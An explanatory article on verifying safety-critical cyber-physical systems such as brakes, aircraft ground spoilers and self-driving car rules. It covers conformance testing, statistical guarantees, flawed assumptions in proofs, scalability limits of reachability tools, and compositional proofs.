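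In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) used a test bench with a real brake disc, caliper and hydraulic unit. They ran eight tests simulating braking from 100 km/h and recorded the pressure and braking torque for 1.5 seconds in each. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the disc was dry, wet or previously corroded. No single deterministic model described all the tests accurately, and modeling every combination of conditions separately would have required 96 models. A single reachset-conformant model, fitted to six of the tests, also covered the other two.

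That is a mild check, because the two held-out tests used a dry, uncorroded disc and each of their temperature ranges had already occurred in at least one of the other six tests, though not in the same combination. The team then doubled one setting of the pressure controller and ran a ninth test. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into that test, the pressure rose faster than the model allowed. This one measurement showed that the software change had made the old model wrong. The team then enlarged the disturbances to cover the new test without refitting the whole model.

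The paper's main theoretical result is that if each part of a machine has a reachset-conformant model, connecting the models in the same way as the parts gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole machine. This is true for parts in series, in parallel and in feedback loops, as long as the feedback takes at least one time step. It works because the first model covers everything the first part can send out, so the second model receives every input that the second part could receive, and so on. Suppliers can therefore test a hydraulic unit and a brake disc separately, before anyone has built the complete brake.

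### What a clean series of tests is worth

Tests can't prove conformance, but they can limit how often violations occur. Suppose that engineers have a finished model and carry out 1,000 new braking tests, all of which stay within its predictions. If a fraction p of all brakings violated the model, the chance that 1,000 independent tests would include no violation is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

For p = 0.3%, this is about 5%. The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.3% of brakings. In general, n tests without a violation give a bound of roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million needs about three million tests.

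A bound of 0.3% is weak for a part that people use constantly. A car that brakes 100 times a day could still violate the model about twice a week. Most of these violations might be harmless, since a car can depart from the model's predictions without crashing, but the proof would not apply to any of them.

The calculation also requires tests that played no part in building the model. If engineers used the same 1,000 tests to set the disturbance sizes, all of them would lie within the predictions automatically. The two November 2026 papers get a guarantee from the fitting data anyway, using a branch of statistics called scenario theory. With a single disturbance size α, only the most extreme test determines the result, and removing any other test would change nothing. A new test can violate the model only if it is more extreme than all n earlier ones. If all n + 1 tests come from the same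 source, the chance of this is at most 1/(n + 1). With d disturbance sizes, at most d tests determine the result, so the average probability that the model covers a new test is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also give a version with a confidence level. The probability that the model covers at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tests is no less than

1 − Σ C(n, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

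where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. For d = 1, the sum is just (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in the braking example. With six disturbance sizes and 1,000 tests, the 95% bound on violations rises from 0.3% to just over 1%. Nobody has to know how the disturbances are distributed, which is a real advance on the 2024 method, which came with no guarantee for new data.

The formula also shows how little the brake experiment guarantees. Its main model has six disturbance sizes and six fitting tests, so the average coverage is at least 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A neural-network model of the hydraulic unit had 18 sizes and eight tests, for which the formula gives a negative number and so no guarantee. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would take many more tests, with more varied conditions and inputs. With six sizes, guaranteeing an average coverage of 99% would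 take 599 tests.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff used more data, from simulations of a pendulum 5% longer and a quadrotor drone 5% heavier than their models, and from recordings of a real KUKA industrial robot. For each system, they repeatedly fitted models to 200 test cases and checked them on 100 new ones. On the robot, the models covered about 98% of the new cases, compared with a guaranteed average of about 97%. In a separate check on the pendulum, only 5 of 2,400 fitted models had less than the promised coverage, and the confidence level allowed for 24. The choice of conformance relation also mattered. On the pendulum and the quadrotor, models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new traces, while models fitted for trace conformance reproduced 97–98% of them with reachable sets of almost the same size.

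All these guarantees assume that future conditions resemble the tests. The confidence formula requires independent tests drawn from the same distribution as later use, and the brake paper requires the new test to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. A thousand brakings by one car on one dry afternoon satisfy neither condition for winter driving. If engineers deliberately choose demanding tests, the guarantee applies only to similarly demanding conditions, not to ordinary traffic. The robot experiment met the requirement because its old and new cases were random excerpts from the same pool of recordings, so it doesn't test how the model would perform after a change of tool or load.

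The guarantees are also narrower than the word "conformant" suggests. If the sensors are noisy, the guarantees apply to the measured values, not the true ones. They cover only runs no longer than the test cases, which lasted half a second in the pendulum and robot experiments, whereas the braking theorem covers drives of any length.

### Why not make the model as wide as possible?

Allowing larger disturbances in a model makes it more likely to conform to the real machine, but makes the safety property harder to prove. A model that allowed a car to brake at any rate from zero upwards would conform to every car on every road, but it would be useless because a car in this model might never stop.

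Suppose the car from the three tests is moving at 20 m/s, with an obstacle 35 m away, and starts to brake. If it brakes at exactly 6 m/s², it stops in 33.3 m and the proof succeeds. With α = 0.6, the model allows braking as weak as 5.4 m/s², which takes 37 m, so the proof fails. If the engineer triples α, as EDGAR's validation data required, the weakest braking is 4.2 m/s² and the car needs 47.6 m. As with any over-approximation, the failed proofs are inconclusive, because the real car may well stop in time in all three cases.

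Several steps in the method make the predicted range of behavior wider than the machine's actual range. For the quadrotor, allowing for the errors of the straight-line approximations made the reachable sets 7 to 30% larger, depending on how strong the disturbances were. Standard verification tools then allow for the same errors a second time. The brake model assembled from separately tested parts made wider predictions than a model fitted to the whole brake, because it has to allow for both parts being at their worst at the same time, even if this never happens on the bench.

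A better physical model can reduce some of this width. On the brake bench, the model based on the equations of the hydraulic unit had narrower reachable sets than the model that replaced those equations with a neural network. More tests can't narrow the sets if engineers keep all the old data, because each new measurement either already lies inside them or forces them to grow. Engineers can also narrow the model by restricting the conditions it covers. A model for dry roads alone would allow shorter gaps between cars, but the car would then have to detect, while driving, whether the road was dry.

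## How can a valid proof approve an unsafe design?

A design can be dangerous even if its model fits the machine well and the proof about the model is correct. This happens when engineers prove a different statement from the one they need. Their specification may rely on sensor signals that usually, but not always, match the conditions that matter for safety, or their assumptions may exclude the situations in which the controller would fail.

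### Requirements and specifications

People who use a lift want it to stop level with the floor. The lift's software can't observe this directly, because it only receives signals from sensors in the shaft and switches a motor on and off. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, therefore distinguishes a requirement from a specification. A requirement, R, is a condition that people want the machine to bring about in the world. A specification, S, is a condition on the signals that pass between the software and the world. (This is narrower than the usual meaning, since a specification for a whole closed loop may also mention positions and speeds.) The link between them is domain knowledge, W, meaning facts about the world that are true whatever the software does. The argument for a design then has the form

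W, S ⊢ R,

where ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S. Jackson, who writes E instead of W, developed the scheme with Pamela Zave. On a web page about their joint work, Zave sums up its message: for requirements, the environment is "the only thing" that matters.

In Jackson's lift, a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. These facts belong to W. If S requires the software to stop the motor when the sensor switches on, the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. Suppose a worn brake lets the car coast 14 inches. It then halts 5.75 inches above the floor, and passengers may trip. The software still meets S, and a proof of this is still correct, but W is now false, so R no longer follows.

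Jackson adds that W must describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, which is hard to predict when people change their habits in response to the machine. For some requirements, the machine also lacks the signals it needs. For example, an ordinary lift cannot cancel the request of a passenger who gets out early, because it has no way to identify individual passengers.

### The Warsaw overrun

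On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One passenger and one pilot died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft's computers decided whether it had landed.

Besides wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both can be disastrous in flight, so they were required to work on the runway and stay locked in the air. But the computers had to infer from other signals whether the aircraft was on the runway. Each main landing gear leg has a shock absorber, which counted as compressed under a load of at least 6,300 kg. The reversers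 unlocked only when both shock absorbers were compressed. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h).

The design thus relied on the domain knowledge that an aircraft on the runway soon compresses both shock absorbers or spins its wheels. At Warsaw this took too long. The crew had added about 20 knots to the approach speed because other pilots had reported sudden changes of wind, and a strong tailwind made the aircraft even faster over the ground. The pilot also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, but the wings were still carrying much of the weight. The left shock absorber did not register the landing until nine seconds later, with 1,275 m of runway left. The spoilers then took two seconds to open fully, and the reversers took five to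 reach full power. The crew could not override the lock.

A proof that the software met its specification would have succeeded but would have prevented none of this. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. The commission also said that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the manual had affected the crew's actions.

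Even without the lock and its nine-second delay, the aircraft might have run off the end of the runway, though more slowly. At the average deceleration that the commission measured, about 2.1 m/s², it would have needed about 1,820 m to stop from its speed at first touchdown, and 2,030 m of runway remained. At that speed, it would have covered the spare 210 m in less than two and a half seconds. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would have helped here, but the design would then depend on pilots never using it in the air.

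### Contradictory assumptions

At Warsaw, a usually reliable assumption failed during one landing. Engineers can also write down assumptions that can't all be true at once, and then they can prove anything. Suppose that one engineer enters the supplier's minimum braking rate for a car, 6 m/s², and another enters a maximum of 3 m/s² for wet roads. The result is a two-line theorem:

Assume: b ≥ 6 and b ≤ 3.
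Then: a car that never brakes never hits an obstacle.

The theorem is true, and a correct theorem prover will accept it. It covers every car whose brakes satisfy both conditions, but there are no such cars. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

In differential dynamic logic, the same thing can happen inside the model. Engineers write an assumption as a test, and any run that fails the test drops out of the model. A formula [α]Q covers only the runs that remain, so if none remain, it is true whatever Q is. Proving that at least one run exists rules out this case, but not the case where the assumptions leave some harmless runs and remove only the dangerous ones.

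### Two faulty controllers with correct proofs

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) constructed two examples of this subtler problem in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*. In both, KeYmaera X proves that a car never passes an obstacle, even though the car's safety controller is faulty.

Their model repeats four steps. The surroundings place an obstacle on the road, and an ordinary driving program requests an acceleration. The safety controller then either passes on the request or brakes hard, and the car moves for up to T seconds. The controller passes on the request if the gap to the obstacle is at least

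vT + AT²/2,

where v is the car's speed and A its greatest acceleration. This ensures that the car won't reach the obstacle before the next decision, but it leaves out the room the car then needs to stop, which the braking test for a stop sign included.

The model also assumes that whenever the surroundings place the obstacle, it is at least the braking distance v²/2b ahead. This assumption seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car. If a car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle, with T = 1 s, A = 2 m/s² and b = 3 m/s², the controller requires a gap of 1 m, so it approves a request to accelerate at 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has travelled 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It would have to brake at 16.2 m/s² to stop in the remaining 0.1 m, so a real car would hit the obstacle.

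The model's environment then sets the obstacle's position again, and the assumption requires a gap of at least 1.8²/(2·3) = 0.54 m, so the obstacle jumps at least 44 cm further away. The proof ignores every run in which the obstacle stays where it was, because those runs violate the assumption. The controller is proved safe only because the model keeps moving the obstacle out of its way. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller an exploiting controller.

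The proof used a weak invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, which still holds when the car has 10 cm to go. To detect the error, Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition to the proof: in every state that the invariant allows, it must be possible for the obstacle to stay where it is. The weak invariant fails this check, but the stronger invariant from the stop-sign proof, that the gap is always at least v²/2b, passes it. The faulty controller violates this stronger invariant within the first second, so the proof now fails.

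The other example has the same faulty controller but also assumes that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further than its braking distance in one period. The obstacle is always at least the braking distance away, so the car can't hit it, whatever the safety controller does. In the model, the car starts at rest with a braking distance of zero, so it can never set off. Engineers can find this kind of error by removing the safety controller from the model and trying the proof again. If it still succeeds, as it did here, the original proof established nothing about the controller.

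Adding the missing stopping distance, (v + AT)²/2b, to the controller's test fixes the design, and the corrected model passes both checks. The test now requires 1.67 m of clearance for the car at rest, so the controller doesn't let the car accelerate towards an obstacle 1 m away.

The method targets only two kinds of error, and an engineer still has to decide what the surroundings must be free to do. Selvaraj and colleagues also note that there is no general definition of a correct model. Checking the assumption while driving wouldn't help the first car, because the controller would already have accelerated by the time the gap was too short.

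### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On public roads, a car's safety depends on what other drivers do, so any proof has to assume something about them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states that ensuring future safety is impossible without such assumptions. It gives a logical account of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017 at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

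For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + a_accel·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_accel·ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car has response time ρ, greatest acceleration a_accel and weakest braking b_min, and b_max is the front car's hardest braking. The first three terms are the safe distance from the stop-sign example, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

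Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s and a_accel = 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g and the front car at up to 1 g, the safe gap is 40.5 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car that follows this rule, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small, never hits the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* translates its proved model of these rules into Python code in a way that preserves safety, so the proof also applies to the code. If a version of the model has not been proved, a collision in tests of its code points to a fault in that model.

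The proof guarantees that a car following the rules won't cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a motorway can't prevent one of them from swerving into it. The Mobileye paper acknowledges this and argues that a car that had to avoid all such situations could never leave the parking lot. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions were true, there would be no crashes. But passengers surely need the car to avoid being in a crash, and the proof supports that only as far as other drivers behave as assumed.

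The chosen numbers also affect what counts as causing a crash. If the front car in the example brakes at 1.1 g instead of 1 g, the rear car needs a gap of 43.4 m but has only 40.5 m. In the worst case, it obeys every rule and still hits the front car at about 21 km/h. Raising b_max makes such a crash less likely but lengthens the gap. With no limit on b_max, the rear car must treat the front car as already stationary, and the gap grows to 72.4 m. The Mobileye paper therefore calls for regulators to choose reasonable values.

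### Friction, slopes and different cars

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined these assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Weast worked at Intel, which also funded the research, so this was partly a review by the formula's proponents. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it misses some collisions because it compares only the positions where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, its calculated stopping position can be behind the front car's even though the cars would collide before stopping.

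For example, suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the rear car needs 56.25 m to stop and the front car needs 50 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 m. But after t seconds of braking, the gap has changed by −10t + 2t². At 2.5 seconds it has shrunk by 12.5 m, so cars that start 6.25 m apart collide. The original proof assumed that b_min is less than b_max, which rules out this case, but the stated result omitted this condition. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

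Their other objections concern the braking rates. Friction between the tyres and the road limits braking, and it depends on both. If the coefficient of friction is μ, a car on a downhill slope of angle θ can brake at no more than

g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

On ice with μ = 0.1, a 10% slope reduces the maximum braking deceleration to zero, so a car already sliding downhill can't stop. Bends also use grip. If the tyres can supply 0.8 g in total and a bend needs 0.5 g, only about 0.62 g is left for braking.

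Cars also differ, and a single car changes over time. Hot or wet brakes and worn tyres weaken the rear car's braking, while the front car may stop faster than b_max if its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Even on the same stretch of road, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

Assuming the worst about all of this would make the rules unusable. In the 90 km/h example, assuming that the rear car brakes at 0.05 g, as on ice, instead of 0.6 g increases the safe gap from 40.5 m to 695 m.

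The Mobileye paper had already suggested different parameters for wet, icy and snowy roads. Koopman and colleagues develop this idea by dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat, dry motorway or steep, icy road. Engineers prove safety within each region using that region's worst case, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right region. Koopman and colleagues concede that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it leaves the proofs intact and lets the car use evidence such as temperature and recent rain. The method still requires W to be true, because a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will rely on the wrong proof.

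An industry standard now covers some of these assumptions. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, according to a status report by IEEE (2022). In 2025, IEEE approved an amendment to the standard, in a project to add scenarios and types of road user. A companion document (IEEE, 2024) covers how to choose values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check them. IEEE cautions that complying with this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A shared standard can help settle what a careful driver may expect of others, but manufacturers still have to establish how much grip their own cars have.

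## How does size limit what can be verified?

In the stop-sign proof, only the car's position and speed change. A real braking system also has fluid pressures, disc temperatures, wheel speeds and several computers, all affecting one another. Engineers who try to verify a model of that size face three obstacles. For some kinds of model, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the model is safe. For others, an algorithm exists but could take thousands of years. Some proofs take experts years to write, even though a computer can check them easily.

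### Problems that no algorithm can solve

The reachability problem is to determine whether a model can ever get into a given state, such as a collision. An algorithm can always do this for models with ordinary clocks. But Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that a single clock that can pause makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

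The method is to simulate a computer inside the model. As Mitra explains in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Henzinger and his co-authors used a two-counter machine. This program can only add one to either of two counters, subtract one, and check whether a counter is zero, but it can carry out any computation.

A physical model can count with water tanks if a level of 1/2ⁿ in a tank stands for the number n. To add one, the model drains this tank at 2 units a second while filling an empty tank at 1 unit a second. The first tank is empty after 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ seconds, when the second holds 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which stands for n + 1. With similar steps for subtracting and for detecting zero, a few tanks can run any program. If the unsafe state is defined as "the program has stopped", an algorithm that decided safety for every such model would also decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing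 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem shows that no single algorithm works for every model. It may still be possible to prove that a particular machine is safe, and tools work around the limit in three ways.

One option is to accept only restricted models. Henzinger and his co-authors showed that reachability is decidable for a class of models in which each variable's rate stays within fixed limits, provided that the model resets a variable whenever its limits change. The tanks in the example do not meet this condition, because each has to keep its contents when it changes from filling to draining.

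Another option is to limit the length of the runs. If rates are constant and the model may change mode at most 50 times, there are finitely many sequences of modes to check. A limit on time alone may not be enough, because the tanks can count from zero to any number in less than one second if each step takes half as long as the one before (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …). But a controller that acts every hundredth of a second takes only 100 steps in that time. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues use such limits for drone missions. The drone moves in discrete steps, and the engineer sets the maximum number of obstacles and no-fly zones. A solver then either finds a map and a flight that break the rules or shows that none exists within the limits. Ain and colleagues call the second result "bounded correctness", since one more obstacle could change it.

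The third way is over-approximation, which gives up the promise of an answer, because the result can be inconclusive.

### Why each new variable multiplies the work

Even a decidable problem can be too large to solve in practice. The simplest way to search a physical model is to divide the range of each variable into cells and work out which cells lead to which others. With 100 cells per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, six give 10¹² and ten give 10²⁰. A computer that processed a billion cells a second would finish the six-variable model in 17 minutes, but the ten-variable model would take more than 3,000 years. This growth is called state explosion. Software causes it too, because 30 on/off settings have over a billion combinations.

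Even a modest model can have ten variables. In a standard test problem about one car in traffic, five variables describe the car's steering angle, heading, speed and two position coordinates, and the planned path that its controller follows adds another five. A coarser grid would require less computation, but with ten cells for speeds up to 50 m/s, the model couldn't distinguish 11 m/s from 14 m/s.

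According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), engineers who use such finite models must choose between algorithms that produce a small model slowly and algorithms that quickly produce a large one, which then takes a lot of computation to search.

### Following sets of states

Reachability tools avoid the grid by tracking a whole set of states at once. A tool starts with a simple shape that contains every possible starting state. It computes where the equations carry that shape in one short time step, enlarges the result to allow for disturbances and for motion between steps, and checks whether it touches the unsafe states. It then repeats the process from the enlarged shape. Storing a box takes two numbers per variable, or 20 in ten dimensions, so the storage needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables.

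When a tool approximates sets of states with simple shapes, the error can grow with every step. Suppose the tool stores sets as upright boxes and the system's states move in a circle, as the position and speed of a weight on a spring do in suitable units. After a step of an eighth of a turn, a square set of states has become a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step starts from this larger box. After eight steps the real states are back where they began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, and after two turns it is 256 times as wide.

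Shapes that can turn with the motion, such as zonotopes, remove this error. But disturbances make a zonotope more complicated at each step, so tools have to simplify it from time to time, which enlarges it.

Nonlinear equations create a worse problem. Air resistance, for example, depends on the square of the speed, v², and many tools replace such a term with a straight line near the centre of the current set. If the speed may differ from the centre value by up to w, the line is wrong by up to w², so doubling the width of the set quadruples the maximum error. The tool must add this error to the set, which makes the next error larger still. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of ten variables gives 1,024 pieces.

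### How one system reached a billion variables

In an affine system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. With no nonlinear terms to approximate, tools can verify much larger models. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) analysed heat spreading through a block. They modelled the block as a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, each with its own temperature, and computed the highest temperature the centre could reach.

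After the constants have been absorbed into an extra variable, the state at time t is

x(t) = e^(At)·x(0),

where A contains the weights and e^(At) is a matrix that carries every starting state to its state at time t. For a million variables, this matrix already has 10¹² entries and fills 8 terabytes. But the safety question rarely needs all of them. Bak and colleagues compute only

C·e^(At)·E,

where E describes how the starting states can vary and C picks out the quantities that matter for safety. In the heat problem, the only uncertainty was the starting temperature of one heated region, and the only quantity that mattered was the temperature at the centre. The huge matrix therefore shrinks to a single number for each time step. A itself was manageable because each point exchanges heat only with its six neighbours, so nearly all its entries are zero.

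The calculation took either 13 hours 26 minutes or about 30 hours; the paper gives both figures. It checked the system at 1,000 separate moments but not between them, and it used ordinary rounded arithmetic without guaranteed bounds, because methods with such bounds could not have handled a system this large. Another of the paper's test problems had 76 million variables, but it consisted of 2.7 million independent copies of the same helicopter model. A billion variables is therefore a record for systems with a very favourable structure. If every variable could start anywhere and every one mattered for safety, the reduction would not make the calculation any smaller.

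### What the tools could do in 2026

Developers of verification tools compare them each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for linear equations, where the two entrants were CORA and JuliaReach. On a version of the heat problem with 125,000 variables, CORA took 20 minutes, while JuliaReach took 53 minutes and checked only separate moments in time. Neither tool produced a result for a million variables.

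The competition also included randomly generated systems. Developers could not adjust their tools for these systems because they had not seen them. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, while JuliaReach solved none with more than 100. The generator made only systems that settle quickly, which helps keep errors from building up.

A tool can still fail on a small model if the model can switch modes at many different times. One problem uses four variables to model a spacecraft approaching a space station. When the spacecraft aborted its approach after exactly 120 minutes, the tool JuliaReach needed about a second. When the spacecraft could abort at any moment between 50 and 150 minutes, JuliaReach gave no result, although another tool, CORA, succeeded in two minutes.

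For nonlinear equations, the number of variables is far smaller. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) tested six tools on seven problems. The table gives times for the hardest version of each problem and leaves out results for simplified versions.

| Problem | Variables | Tools with a result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey populations | 2 | 4 | 1.6–81 |
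| Chemical reaction | 3 | 5 | 0.2–6,432 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 3 | 37–141 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 4 | 0.4–1,028 |
| Enzyme reactions | 7 | 5 | 0.9–1,820 |
| Car in traffic | 10 | 3 | 32–573 |
| Electrical power network | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | 1 | 299 |

In the power network, the task was to show that the generators return to normal after a fault lasting 0.03 seconds. CORA did this in five minutes, using a decomposition based on knowledge of power systems. Another tool, DynIbex, covered only half a second of the required five seconds, and with less uncertainty than the problem specified. For the oscillators, CORA had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and shrink the reachable set twice, because it would otherwise "explode in size".

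Missing results do not always mean that a problem was too large. Some tools cannot express algebraic equations or changes of mode at all. The times also depend heavily on the method. In the chemical reaction, the concentrations x, y and z change at the rates

−αx + βyz, αx − βyz − γy² and γy².

The task was to show that x + y + z stays almost constant. DynIbex followed the sets of states step by step and took nearly two hours on the hardest version. The rates of change of x, y and z add up to exactly zero, so the sum cannot change, and KeYmaera X used this fact to prove the result in 0.2 seconds for every value of α, β and γ and for unlimited time. KeYmaera X did poorly on the enzyme reactions, where no such shortcut was available, and needed 23 million proof steps to cover 0.1 of the required 20 time units.

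### Searching for certificates

The proof about the chemical reaction succeeded because one simple fact covered every state. A barrier certificate works in the same way. PRoTECT, a tool that searches for such certificates, proved the enzyme model safe for unlimited time in 4.4 seconds. A common method is to search for a polynomial certificate and prove the necessary inequalities by writing expressions as sums of squares. A polynomial of degree four has 330 coefficients with seven variables, 1,001 with ten, and about 4.6 million with a hundred. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), sum-of-squares methods rarely work for more than ten state variables.

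Abate describes an alternative in which the certificate is a neural network. A program samples the model's behaviour and trains the network to satisfy the certificate's conditions on those samples. A solver then uses the model's equations to look for any state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, training continues with that state included. If it shows there are none, the network is a valid certificate. An error in training can therefore slow the search, but it cannot produce a false proof as long as the solver is correct. Abate says certificates could reduce state explosion because they don't require a finite model of the whole system. Size is still a problem, because the solver has to rule out failures everywhere, which gets harder as the model and the network grow.

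### Proving the parts separately

Engineers build large machines from parts, and they can try to prove them safe in the same way. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each part an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it sends out. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the proof for each part to two implications:

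- if the part is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is safe;
- if the part is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

A simplified brake has a pump and a disc. At each step, the pump's new pressure is 0.5p + 50a, where p is the old pressure in bar and a is the driver's demand, from 0 to 1. If p is at most 100, the new pressure is at most 50 + 50 = 100. The disc's new temperature above its surroundings is 0.9T + 0.4p, where T is the old value in degrees. If T is at most 400 and p is at most 100, the new value is at most 360 + 40 = 400. The first calculation establishes the pressure limit used in the second, so if the brake starts within both limits, the disc never gets more than 400 degrees hotter than its surroundings.

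Each of these proofs involves only one part's state. For a machine with ten parts of two variables each, a grid for the whole machine would have 10⁴⁰ cells, while ten separate grids would have 100,000 in total.

The remaining work is at the interfaces. If a supplier replaces the pump with one that guarantees only 110 bar, the proof about the disc no longer applies, and the best limit its equation supports is 440 degrees. Someone has to notice the change and decide whether 440 is acceptable. Engineers must also choose the interface conditions, and a strict assumption makes one part easier to prove safe but its neighbour harder.

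Feedback can make the argument circular. Suppose a hot disc also affects the pump, so the pump's proof assumes that T is at most 400. Now each part is safe if the other is. The proof is still valid if each new value depends only on values from the previous step. Both conditions hold at the start, so they hold one step later, and so on. Without this delay, the argument fails. If the only rules are x = y and y = x, then x is at most 1 whenever y is, and vice versa, but both could be 5. Circular arguments about eventual progress can fail too. If each of two robots at a doorway is guaranteed to go through eventually provided the other does, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee.

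For parts that influence each other continuously, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* names small-gain arguments as the main approach. Suppose that an error y in the second part and an outside disturbance d cause an error of at most g₁y + d in the first part, and that an error x in the first causes at most g₂x in the second. Then x ≤ g₁g₂x + d, so if g₁g₂ is less than 1,

x ≤ d / (1 − g₁g₂).

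With g₁ = g₂ = 0.5, the feedback enlarges the disturbance by at most a third. With g₁g₂ = 0.9, the feedback may enlarge it tenfold, and when g₁g₂ is 1 or more, the argument gives no bound.

Capucci and Myers apply assume-guarantee reasoning to stability. A Lyapunov function resembles stored energy. It is zero at the desired resting point and positive elsewhere, and it decreases as the system moves, so the system settles. If a part receives inputs, the function may rise, but only by an amount that the inputs limit. Suppose that x changes at the rate −x + a, where a is an input, and y changes at the rate −y + x. Since 2xa is at most x² + a², these bounds apply:

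- x² changes at a rate of at most −x² + a²;
- y² changes at a rate of at most −y² + x².

Adding the two bounds shows that x² + y² changes at a rate of at most −y² + a². The first part's effect on the second cancels the first part's own decrease, so the combined bound no longer shows that x settles. Counting the first part twice solves this, because 2x² + y² changes at a rate of at most −x² − y² + 2a². Capucci and Myers call the spare decrease slack, and their rules determine how much remains after parts are connected. They develop the algebra and leave practical tools to future work.

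In a large network, checking that the parts fit together can itself take a lot of computation. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) finds a certificate for each part from that part's own data, then tests whether the certificates are compatible. To reduce the computation, the paper replaces this single test of the whole network with small inequalities for a special class of systems.

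No compositional proof covers a connection that is missing from the diagram. Heat from the brake disc might disturb a nearby wheel sensor, or the pump might draw so much current that a computer restarts. The proofs about the pump, the disc and their connection would still be correct. Engineers who split a machine into parts for a proof therefore assume that they know every way the parts affect one another.

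### The work of writing a proof

The best-known figures for human effort come from seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs run. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code met its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, while the proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel.

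About nine of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would need only six. These figures are out of date because AI systems now write many such proofs. They also cover only software, so they don't include the work of modelling anything physical, such as a tyre or a patient.

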